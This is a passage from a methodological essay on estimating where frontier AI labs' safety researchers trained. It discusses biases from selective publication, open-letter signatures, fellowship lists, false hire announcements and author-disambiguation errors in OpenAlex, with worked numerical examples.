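The looser rule includes 40 people who should not be counted, and few of them trained at the university, so its share comes out too low. The stricter rule removes most of them but also loses 30 of the 80 researchers. Those who remain publish more, and in this example the university's graduates publish more than most, so its share comes out too high. With different numbers, the looser rule could overstate the share and the stricter rule understate it, or both could err in the same direction. A study that reports the share under both rules at least shows how much the result depends on the choice.

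The two-paper rule also needs a time limit. Without one, it counts somebody who wrote three papers and left in 2023. Requiring both papers to be from the past 18 months would exclude that person, but the rule would still miss a researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 and has published once.

A better rule for most purposes is to require one recent safety paper under the lab's name plus one other piece of evidence that safety is the person's main work, such as a contribution statement, a team page or a second paper. This takes longer to apply, but it does not penalise new researchers, and a team page can also confirm people who have never published. The estimator can test any rule by thoroughly researching a sample of 20 names it kept and 20 it dropped. If six of the dropped names turn out to be safety researchers and two of the kept ones do not, the rule is too strict for that lab, and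 the sample gives a rough idea of how many researchers it missed.

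## What selective publication leaves out

A roster built from papers includes only people who are named on them. Safety staff from some universities are probably more likely to be named than staff from others, which would skew each university's share of the roster as well as leaving it shorter than the real staff list. Whether someone is named depends on their job and on what their lab chooses to publish, and both can be related to where they trained.

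### Staff who rarely sign papers

Much of a lab's safety work never becomes a paper. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, that it evaluates models at set intervals, tests them before release and updates the classifiers that detect misuse. Its Safeguards team works with outside experts to test models on topics covered by its usage policy. Anthropic publishes results of its safety evaluations in system cards, which may not show who ran which test. An engineer who maintains the testing software could work full-time on safety for years without being listed on a paper.

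Teams that publish are easier to find. Anthropic's research page introduces its Alignment, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams, but mentions Safeguards only as a team that Societal Impacts works with. Even the research teams keep some of their work private, since the Transparency Hub describes their two blogs as carrying "some of these research findings".

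Google has a large group of this kind, a 90-person AI responsibility team that it is moving out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (August 2026). The team is three times as large as Stephen McAleese's estimate of DeepMind's technical safety staff. A study that defines safety broadly might count all 90, but a search for papers with a DeepMind affiliation would probably find few of them before the move and even fewer after it.

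### Publication rules at the three labs

Labs also hold back papers their researchers have written or would like to write. The press reported this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, but most reports concern research in general or work outside safety, so they are only indirect evidence about safety authors.

The most detailed reporting is about Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The main rule is that "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before release, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing.

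DeepMind blocks some papers entirely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these include papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models and papers that compare Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. Another example, from Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, is research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These rules are based on commercial value and do not single out safety, but they could easily apply to safety work. A study of how a rival's model fails might be red-teaming, and an unflattering comparison might be about how safe Gemini is. Lennart Finke (2026) also gives some second-hand evidence in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, writing that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have a harder time getting resources or permission to publish.

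A six-month publication delay mainly hides recent hires. Someone who joined DeepMind in January 2026 and finished a first paper in July would still be missing from a roster dated 1 December. The roster would then partly reflect where DeepMind used to recruit. A complete ban on publishing about a topic distorts the roster more, because the people who work on that topic may never appear.

In a later dispute at DeepMind, employees in London have objected to a non-disparagement agreement that many of them signed as a condition of employment, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The agreement doesn't directly affect author lists, but it may make staff less willing to tell outsiders who works on what.

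The best-known complaint about selective publication at OpenAI involves economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over it. Most definitions of a safety researcher would exclude economists, so the episode helps little in estimating how many safety authors are missing.

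A Reuters investigation in October 2026 concerned safety work by independent auditors. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, both companies tried to control what these auditors could publish. Anthropic admitted approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as a way to protect confidential information. The auditors are not lab employees, so a staff roster should leave them out anyway.

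Anthropic has said more than the other labs about publishing safety research, though not always consistently. One reader of Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* took it to mean that the company generally keeps capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) private and publishes the rest. One of its founders said on a podcast that Anthropic publishes its safety research. Another said that it decides case by case, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress.

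An outside critic once counted only about five Anthropic papers in a year and suspected that the company was withholding work on defences against misuse. Another reader had heard a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic had too few people able to judge what was safe to release. If the critic was right about which topics were missing, a roster built from that year's papers would underrepresent people who worked on defences and overrepresent interpretability researchers.

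### Two counts of published work

Finke tried to measure how much of the labs' research is about safety by classifying what they publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to a version of Gemini, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. To his surprise, the share of publications about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI.

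A reader pointed out that Finke's program seemed to have searched Anthropic's main research page but not its *Alignment Science Blog*, the only place many of its safety posts appear. The reader gave a Claude-generated list of 15 examples, nearly all about safety, which would raise Anthropic's total by about a sixth. If most are recent, as seems likely, the omission could explain part of the decline. Finke replied that he would have to make a second version that included the blog. Anyone who searched the same pages to estimate where researchers were trained would also miss the people who wrote those posts.

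Another reader objected more fundamentally that public output cannot answer Finke's question. This reader thought the relevant measure was the share of work on frontier language models that goes into safety, and the labs publish little of their work on those models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which makes its safety share look small. Finke asked whether filtering out the unrelated research would be enough, or whether only non-public data could answer the question. He wrote that he had never worked at a lab but would have expected at least the successful results to be published after about six months. The reader answered that non-public data was necessary because frontier labs rarely share research that improves their models' capabilities.

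That objection is a convincing criticism of Finke's percentages, because unpublished capabilities research distorts the ratio of safety work to everything else. It matters less for a roster of safety researchers, which does not use that ratio. The same reader thought that many labs were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. Finke's own main caveat, that he treated every output as one unit, matters more here. A post by one person counts as much as a paper by thirty, although the paper could add thirty names to a roster.

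*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger collection of 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 come from six American universities. The definition of safety and reliability is broad and includes policy research and harms that appear after a product's release.

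The paper gives 9,439 as the total number of generative AI papers, but the "all generative AI" row of its table lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 corporate papers, or 8,261 in total. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so the row almost certainly leaves them out. If so, safety accounts for 383 of 2,540 corporate papers (15%). Dividing by 2,157, as the row's label suggests, would give 18%.

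Strauss and colleagues have released their data, which makes the 383 papers a convenient place to look for names. The collection still has gaps that would affect a roster:

- OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers, so the team took these from the company's website. A study that relied on OpenAlex alone would have missed Anthropic's authors altogether.
- The team excluded system cards, where much of the internal evaluators' work appears.
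- A 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing except for an earlier version.
- For DeepMind, the search required terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the team counted all the research on their websites, so the filter was stricter for DeepMind.

Strauss and colleagues also give an adjusted total of 255 corporate safety papers, in which each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. This is a sensible way to compare output, but a roster should count both authors in full.

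Their data offer some support for the reports about DeepMind. Several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and DeepMind's decline was the second steepest, after Meta's. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research towards products probably contributed. These figures cover all generative AI papers, so DeepMind's safety output may have fallen by less or not at all.

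Company totals are hard to compare with these figures. Google (2025) claims more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, not far below the total Strauss and colleagues found for all five companies. But Google's count covers the whole company and a wider subject, so a roster based on those papers would include many people outside DeepMind's safety teams.

### Which way the bias runs

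Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, 40 of whom (20%) trained at university A. If 80% of those 40 appear on papers, but only 50% of the other 160 do, the roster will include 32 people from A and 80 from elsewhere. A's share of the roster is then 32 of 112, or 29%, which is nine points too high even though every name is correct.

The general rule is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of people who trained at A divided by the number who did not. Among all staff, the odds are 40 to 160, or 0.25. Publication keeps 80% of the first number and 50% of the second, so:

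observed odds = true odds × (A graduates' chance of appearing ÷ other people's chance of appearing)

In the example, the odds are 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.4. The share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

The bias depends only on the ratio between the two chances. Different values for the same 200 people give these results:

| A graduates who appear | Others who appear | A's share of the roster |
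|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 32 of 112 (29%) |
| 50% | 50% | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 10% | 10% | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 50% | 80% | 20 of 148 (14%) |

If A's graduates are as likely as other staff to appear on the roster, the roster gives an unbiased estimate of A's share, even if it covers only a tenth of the staff. A roster of 20 names would still be unreliable, but it would be as likely to overstate A's share as to understate it. If A's graduates are less likely to appear, the roster understates A's share.

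A given ratio inflates small shares by a larger factor than big ones. With a ratio of 1.6, a university that trained 5% of the staff would seem to have trained about 8%, an increase of more than half, while one that trained 50% would seem to have trained about 62%, an increase of less than a quarter.

The ratio is probably above one for the large machine-learning departments, because the alignment and interpretability teams that recruit from them publish more than safeguards and policy teams do. It could easily be below one for a university whose graduates mostly go into security or internal testing.

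Differences between labs can also reverse the bias. Suppose a London university sends graduates to DeepMind but very few to the other labs. If DeepMind publishes less of its safety work than the other two, a roster that pools all three labs will understate that university's share, even if its graduates publish as often as their colleagues at DeepMind.

### Checking a roster for the bias

An estimator cannot calculate the ratio from papers alone, because it depends on people who are not on them. Measuring it directly requires a list that also includes those people, such as a team page. With only papers, an estimator can still check whether a university's share differs between people who publish a lot and people who publish little. If it does, the share among those who publish nothing probably differs from both.

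**By role.** Suppose that 90 of the 200 staff in the example are researchers, all of whom appear on papers, and that 20% of the other 110 staff appear. University A trained 30 of the researchers and 10 of the others. The roster will then contain 30 researchers and 2 other staff from A, the same 32 of 112 as before. A's share is 33% of the researchers on the roster (30 of 90) and 9% of the other staff (2 of 22). Both figures match the true shares within those roles, so the whole error comes from the overrepresentation of researchers on the roster. An estimator who knows how many people work in each role can correct it by reweighting.

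A university's higher share at labs that publish less is weak evidence of bias, because labs also recruit from different places. Following people within one lab is more informative. For instance, an analyst could take everyone who signed a DeepMind safety paper in 2023 and whose public profile still lists DeepMind, then check who has published since the publication rules tightened. If 18 of 24 graduates of university A have done so (75%), compared with 30 of 60 other people (50%), the ratio is 1.5. This estimate leaves out anyone who had never published by 2023, so the ratio for the whole staff could be larger.

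Conference papers go through outside review, preprints do not, and a blog post can be quicker to write than either. An estimator can start with people who have conference papers, then add those who appear only on preprints, and then those who appear only on the labs' blogs. If A's share is 35% in the first group, 25% in the second and 18% in the third, its graduates are concentrated among the people who publish most formally. Each share should count only the new names, because running totals include the earlier groups and would make the decline look smaller.

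**By author position.** In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, while the middle authors often include engineers who helped with part of it. Suppose that 40 of the 112 people on the roster have been first author at least once, and that 14 of those 40 (35%) trained at A. Of the other 72, 18 (25%) trained at A, a gap of ten points. Comparing the first authors with the whole roster, where A's share is 29%, would understate the gap as six points, because the roster includes the first authors. With groups this small, a ten-point gap could easily arise by chance.

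Strauss and colleagues weighted all of a paper's authors equally, so anyone using their collection for this test would have to get the author order from the papers themselves. They should also exclude papers that list authors alphabetically or credit several people equally.

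## Adding names from team pages, announcements and other public lists

A search of papers misses safety staff who have never published one, but they may be named on a team page, in a news report about a new hire or among the signatories of an open letter. Most of these records only show that someone works at a lab, so an estimator usually needs a second record to confirm that the person's main work is safety.

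| Source | Who puts the name there | Who is usually missing | Date to record | What else to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team page or post | The team or the lab | Junior staff | Publication, or the date of an archived copy | Nothing, if it is recent and names the person as a member |
| Hiring or departure post | The person | People who change jobs quietly | Start or leaving date, if given | A description of the work |
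| Press report | A journalist | Little-known people | The event, not the article | Confirmation from the person or lab, and a description of the work |
| Organisation chart | A journalist | Almost everyone who manages nobody | Last update | Evidence that the person does or directs safety work |
| Fellowship list | The programme, or alumni who answer a survey | People who never took part | The cohort, with a separate date for the lab job | Proof of the current job and its subject |
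| Speaker list | The event's organisers | People who don't give talks | The event | A record that the job is current and concerns safety |
| Open letter | The signatory | People who disagree or stay anonymous | The day someone copied the list | A description of the work |

### What a safety team tells outsiders about itself

A detailed account of a team's work may name very few of its members. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described seven areas of research at Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The only members they named were themselves and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team. They gave no headcount and did not say where anyone trained.

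The post is still a good starting point, because it links to the team's papers and mentions work that has not led to any. For example, most of the effort in amplified oversight (helping weak overseers supervise stronger AI systems) goes into experiments that the team has not yet published, so an estimator needs to look elsewhere for the people who run them. The post also links to a list of outside projects that the team advised, more than 70 in two years. Researchers on those projects should stay off the roster unless another record shows that they work at the lab.

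The team's previous update, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), named a leadership team of Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. It also reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in 2024 up to its publication. Together, these rates put the team at 1.9 times its size at the start of 2023, so even a perfect roster from the end of 2022 would have covered at most 53% of its members.

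A reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked how big the team was, and one of its authors replied that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on whom one counted. That range excluded people working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness (making models resist attacks). A year later, Stephen McAleese estimated 30 for DeepMind, the bottom of that range.

The team's boundaries also differ between the two updates. In 2024 the team included the Frontier Safety group, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. By 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, that work had spread across a huge number of teams at Google. A roster limited to the named team would leave out some of these people even if their jobs had not changed.

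The team's blog has a copy of the 2024 update with "October 2024" in its title, but the 2026 post dates the update to August. The estimator should use the earlier date, because reposting a list does not confirm that anyone on it still works there.

### Signatures on open letters

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatures, saved on GitHub on 28 July, the day the statement appeared. It lists 1,134 people, of whom 867 gave their names. The total includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 on 2 August. Because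 the list was still growing, anyone who uses a copy needs to record the date it was made.

Signatories described their own jobs, and only about 40 of the 867 gave a role that clearly relates to safety. Many of the others wrote "Member of Technical Staff" or named only their employer. Searching the list for words such as "safety" and "alignment" would miss Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, who are listed only under Google, and Jan Leike, who is listed only under Anthropic. It would also include a recruiter for OpenAI's safety research, and it would overrepresent OpenAI, whose signatories stated a safety role more often than Anthropic's did.

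For most signatories, the letter shows where they worked in July 2026 but not what they worked on. A few entries give more detail. Zachary Kenton signed as the leader of Google's amplified oversight team, whose recent experiments are unpublished, so the estimator can add at least one person from that group. Callum McDougall signed as a research engineer in Deep Alignment, one of the seven areas in the DeepMind post.

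People who sign a letter about slowing AI down probably worry about its risks more than their colleagues do. That may help in finding safety researchers, but the signatories are not a random sample of them. The sample also loses people who sign anonymously, who were about 24% of signatories in the July copy and, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*, roughly half for a letter about military uses of AI earlier in the year. If staff on work visas are more reluctant to sign publicly, the named signatories will underrepresent universities outside the United States.

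Letter organisers often verify that signatories are real or work where they say, but these checks don't confirm that they work on safety. The Future of Life Institute uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. A page that claims to verify names can also be a parody. *Open Letter*, which parodies the letter by Google and OpenAI employees, lists executives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril as current employees and offers to verify new signatures by work email. A program that copies only the names would miss the disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

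### Fellowship lists

Organisers of research fellowships know who took part and often where those people went next. The largest public example is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its mentor lists are probably better evidence of current safety work than its alumni lists, because mentors supervise safety research during the cohort. But mentor lists over-represent senior people with time to supervise.

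MATS analysed a 2025 survey of its alumni, which 123 people answered, but the results include no names or universities. MATS warns that the survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and the figures are hard to reconcile. The cohorts in the table add up to about 86 of 106 respondents at a frontier lab (81%) and about 101 at an AI safety organisation (95%), so most respondents must be counted in both groups. But the text below the table puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+".

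In a call for applications to a later programme, MATS makes the broader claim that more than 200 former fellows work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND. This total mixes labs with government bodies and nonprofits, so readers can't tell from it how many lab employees MATS has trained.

Someone who completes a safety fellowship and then joins a lab does not necessarily work on safety there. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes a survey answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of them. Of those respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, but the report also quotes three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first stage of training a model, and another combined pretraining with alignment work there. Adding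 every MATS alumnus at Anthropic would wrongly include the first, and deciding whether to include the second requires a judgement.

### Announcements favour well-known people

Journalists report on hires that readers will recognise, so their lists can include people who don't work on safety. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes three such people: a new head of infrastructure; a new head of energy, leasing and land; and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The article gives Karpathy's position as "Unknown", then explains that he will build a pretraining team.

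新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's recruitment, covers other kinds of appointment as well as employees. For example, it mentions Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined the trust that oversees the company but is not an employee. It also cites a count, made with Claude, of eight former chief technology officers of billion-dollar startups who had moved to Anthropic. Seven of them took the uninformative title "Member of Technical Staff", which many of their colleagues also have.

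Automated news searches also produce incomplete lists. Keenable, a web-research tool, found 21 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to 1 September 2026 and described them as a minimum set. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* covers nearly the same period and counts 48.

The most visible academic hires of 2026 were professors. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 summarises a report by The Information that leading labs had recruited several well-known professors and that departures were speeding up. But *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that industry increasingly attracts younger and foreign-born researchers. The study covers all AI research, but it suggests that a list of professors in the news is a poor guide to whom the labs hire.

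Press reports that favor senior hires can distort a university's share, as an invented example shows. A lab hires 60 safety researchers in a year, 10 senior and 50 junior. One university trained 5 of the senior hires and 10 of the junior ones, or 25% of the total. Press reports name 8 senior hires, 4 of them from that university, and 5 junior hires, 1 of them from that university. A roster built from the reports would put the university's share at 5 of 13, or 38%. If nearly all of the university's graduates had been junior hires, reports with the same bias would understate its share. Splitting the roster by the year of each person's last degree will show whether a university's lead depends on senior people.

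Reports that a professor has joined a lab need particular care when they mention leave. According to 张, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March 2026 on academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta in July, but it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. Such reports establish that the person has a university post and a job at a lab, but not whether they will return to the university or how much of their working time they spend at the lab, which matters if the study's definition requires more than half. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor quoted in 张's report, expects most colleagues on leave at labs to stay there. That forecast is about the group and can't settle individual cases, so an estimator should look each person up again when the leave is due to end.

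An academic who moves to a lab does not necessarily work on safety there. 张 reports that Bo Li left the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for Meta in July, and Li signed that month's open letter as a director of AI research at Meta. Both records place Li at Meta, but neither describes the work well enough to put Li on a safety roster.

### False and out-of-date announcements

On 19 May 2026, Karpathy announced on X that he had joined Anthropic. Thompson (2026) recounts in *Fact Check* that other users then posted joke announcements in the same format. One falsely reported that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had joined the company, and others named Pope Leo, Albert Einstein and Shrek. DigitEYE India's *Is Sydney Sweeney really in advanced discussions to join Anthropic?* debunked a similar claim about the actress and noted that neither she nor Anthropic had issued a statement.

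A program that collects posts containing "has joined Anthropic" might add names from jokes. A person compiling the roster by hand would leave out Shrek, but less famous names are a greater danger. One joke involved a former bank executive, whom an assistant could easily take for a real hire. Searching for the person and the company together may not expose the joke. A search for Dorsey and Anthropic, for example, could return real results because his company, Block, works with Anthropic on an open-source project. Thompson found no news coverage of Dorsey's supposed move, which is good evidence against it because journalists would have reported it. A lack of coverage means little for a junior researcher, so in those cases the estimator should require a post from the person's own account or a page published by the lab.

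The date of an announcement is not a reliable guide to when a researcher starts a new job. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project at Google DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic in June 2026, but DeepMind's noncompete clauses could delay his start.

Team names also go out of date. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain was taking over on an interim basis. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all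 reported to Jain. Constantin notes in an update that no one disputes that the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, so the disagreement is about whether the team still exists.

Two OpenAI employees listed Preparedness as their team on the July letter. They should stay on the roster, since nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, but the team name is reliable only for the date of the copy. Removing everyone whose old team had disappeared would undercount OpenAI's safety staff, but keeping everyone who once belonged to a safety team would overcount them. For example, Lilian Weng ran safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, left, and reportedly returned in July 2026 to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves. Weng's old title doesn't show whether the new job counts as safety work.

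### Recording where each name came from

The best protection against these errors is to keep one row for each appearance of a name, not one row for each person. Every row should contain:

- the name and job description exactly as the source gives them
- the lab, and the team if the source names one
- the source's title, and who supplied the information
- the date of the event, the date of publication and the date of the copy
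- the original source, if this one repeats another
- how the estimator came to look at it.

Andrea Vallone would have two rows. In January 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) cited a report in The Verge that Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads, had left the company. On 28 July, the open letter listed Vallone as a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic. The first row shows a background in safety and the second a current employer, which together make Vallone a strong candidate for Anthropic's roster. A description of the present job would still be worth finding. Neither row includes where Vallone trained.

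Recording the original source keeps an estimator from counting one report as several. Stan's article relies on a report in Wired, Constantin's on the Financial Times and 张's on The Information. An estimator who finds the same hire in The Information and in 张's summary has only one piece of evidence.

The note on how the estimator found each record matters when comparing lists. If someone looks up only the letter's signatories on team pages, the two lists will overlap more than they would by chance, making any later estimate of how many people are on neither unreliable. The estimator should therefore copy each list in full before checking it against the others. Names that fail a check should stay in the file with a note on why they were excluded, so that nobody adds them again from a repost.

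## Finding each person's education in profiles and databases

A roster lists names and employers but seldom degrees, so an estimator has to look those up elsewhere. The most basic mistake is to use the record of someone else with the same name.

### Matching a name to the right person

OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, a help page on how the database builds its author profiles, lists the six clues its software uses: similar names, shared co-authors, affiliations, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID iDs, which researchers register for themselves. Someone matching by hand can use the same clues, plus dates and the email addresses printed on papers.

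An email address is often enough to identify an author. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) started with 207,107 addresses of journal authors and treated 78% as needing no further work because each was paired with a name that had no other address. A university address shows that a person has a connection to the university but not what kind, and some universities let alumni keep their addresses for life.

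Suppose a Wei Chen appears on a 2026 Anthropic safety paper, and OpenAlex has three profiles under that name. One contains 300 papers on battery materials from a university in Tianjin, one contains eight machine-learning papers from Berkeley, and one contains only the 2026 paper. Two of Chen's co-authors on the 2026 paper also co-wrote the Berkeley papers, which stop in 2025, so the Berkeley researcher very probably moved to Anthropic. An assistant who opened only the single-paper profile would record Chen's training as unknown. If OpenAlex had merged the battery and Berkeley papers into one profile, Chen would wrongly appear to have been at the Tianjin university.

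In *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026) call these errors splitting (one person's papers are spread across several profiles) and lumping, or merging (several people's papers are in one profile). They want evaluations to measure the two separately because their consequences can differ. In a study of academic origins, splitting mostly leaves more people's education unknown, while merging links people to universities they never attended.

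### How often OpenAlex gets authors wrong

Zhao and Chen tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars in the United States and 900 in China:

| | No author identifier | Several identifiers | Either problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 108 (12%) | 54 (6%) | 162 (18%) |
| China | 72 (8%) | 87 (10%) | 159 (18%) |

The higher number of duplicates in China is weak evidence that Chinese names cause more splitting, because the two samples had different proportions of difficult cases. Zhao and Chen began with scholars whose names were linked to two or three email addresses, and after checking them had 523 such people in China and 241 in the United States. They filled the remaining places with people whose names had a single address. They had also discarded every name with more than three addresses, which probably removed many of the most common names.

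The missing identifiers are hard to interpret too. OpenAlex held papers by 869 of the 900 American scholars, so at least 77 of the 108 without an identifier had a paper there. Some of those 77 may have profiles that the search missed, since according to OpenAlex, authors go without a normal profile mainly when their names are missing or unusable, or when they ask for removal. Zhao and Chen collected their reference data using language-model agents with web search, and they give no error rate for the agents.

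The 18% figure is not a reliable estimate for a safety roster, because everyone in the sample was the corresponding author of a paper in a top-quartile journal between 2019 and 2023, whereas safety researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints. In information and electronics, the closest to AI safety of the three fields tested, OpenAlex did much better than in the other two, finding over 90% of the scholars' papers.

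Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, found much more splitting. Porter compared OpenAlex with 30 institutions' publication records for their own researchers, and 35.1% of the people matched had more than one OpenAlex identifier. The records were not limited to five years or to corresponding authors, which gave the software more chances to create a second profile. The figure for Dimensions, a rival database, was only 19.6%, but Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, so the comparison warrants some care. The test also used only journal articles.

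Splitting is a particular problem for recent hires. For a year, Porter followed new papers by researchers with reliable profiles and found that OpenAlex assigned 79% of the papers to the right person. About two-thirds of the rest were under identifiers that OpenAlex had created since November 2025, and nearly all of those identifiers had three papers or fewer. A new graduate's first papers from a lab could easily end up in such a profile, separate from the earlier papers that name a university. Searching by co-author as well as by lab is a good way to find the older profile.

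Merging most affects people with common East Asian names. In *The myth of the academic superstar*, Harzing (2026) examined the data company Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers. Of its 100 most productive entries, 92 had names of Chinese origin, and one, Y Wang, was credited with 40 articles a day. Clarivate's list is an extreme case because it can combine everyone with the same surname and initials, but OpenAlex has similar errors. For instance, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile for a Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications.

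OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that its team had split about 3.2 million merged profiles by looking for conflicting ORCID iDs, but had not finished its work on author matching. In May 2026 a user described a profile that mixed papers on metal alloys with biomedical research and carried the ORCID iD of someone who studies proteins (Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*). Porter's October 2026 data still included 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers with more than 40 institutions each, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions.

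As that profile shows, ORCID iDs can be attached to the wrong person. OpenAlex estimates that its ORCID data is about 95% accurate and says that older versions of its software spread the errors by treating all of the data as correct. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found one author split across five OpenAlex identifiers. It also found 164 suspected cases in which a wrong ORCID iD had kept one person's profiles separate.

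An estimator can catch many bad profiles before using them. Porter's stricter limit of 20 institutions is a reasonable threshold for checking a profile by hand. If two profiles that seem to belong to one person appear on the same paper, at least one must belong to somebody else, because a paper lists each author only once.

### Hospitals and drug companies in the DeepSeek table

Zegart and Johnston took the career histories in their DeepSeek study from OpenAlex in February 2025, before these repairs. They list 65 American institutions with which 49 DeepSeek authors had been affiliated. At least seven are hospitals or health systems, including Boston Children's Hospital and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, and three are the drug companies Otsuka, Pfizer and Amgen. They interpret this variety as a sign that the researchers had engaged with a wide range of American research.

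Merged profiles more likely explain many of these entries, since a machine-learning engineer with a common name will share it with several medical researchers. But odd institutions can also end up in the right person's profile. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, show a record in which the software combined an author's real affiliation with organisations from the funding section and an apparently unrelated South Korean drug company. Their own profiles listed eight and eleven incorrect past institutions. Misread text is the more likely cause of the ORCID and Creative Commons entries in the DeepSeek table, since those names appear on many article pages.

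Another cause, according to Porter, is that some records tag every author of a paper with every institution on it. Some of the medical links may also be real, because machine learning researchers do collaborate with hospitals.

The careers of individual authors are stronger evidence of error than the list of institutions. Bingxuan Wang and Peiyi Wang are listed on all five DeepSeek papers, the last from January 2025, but Zegart and Johnston classify both as having moved to the United States and stayed there. Dejian Yang is also on all five, yet the career history listed under that name goes from China to the drug-research company Pharmaron in the United Kingdom, and then to a university in Sydney. The study also shows Wenfeng Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but Liang studied at Zhejiang University and built a hedge fund in China before founding DeepSeek.

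A sizeable minority of the 49 American connections are probably false, although the published tables cannot show how many. Of the 49 people, 31 had an American affiliation for only one year. Zegart and Johnston read this as a short stay, but a single misattributed paper would produce the same record. False entries can only add countries to a person's history, so they make the number with American experience too high and the number who never left China (111 of 201) too low. Splitting one person's record has the opposite effect, because it hides real periods abroad.

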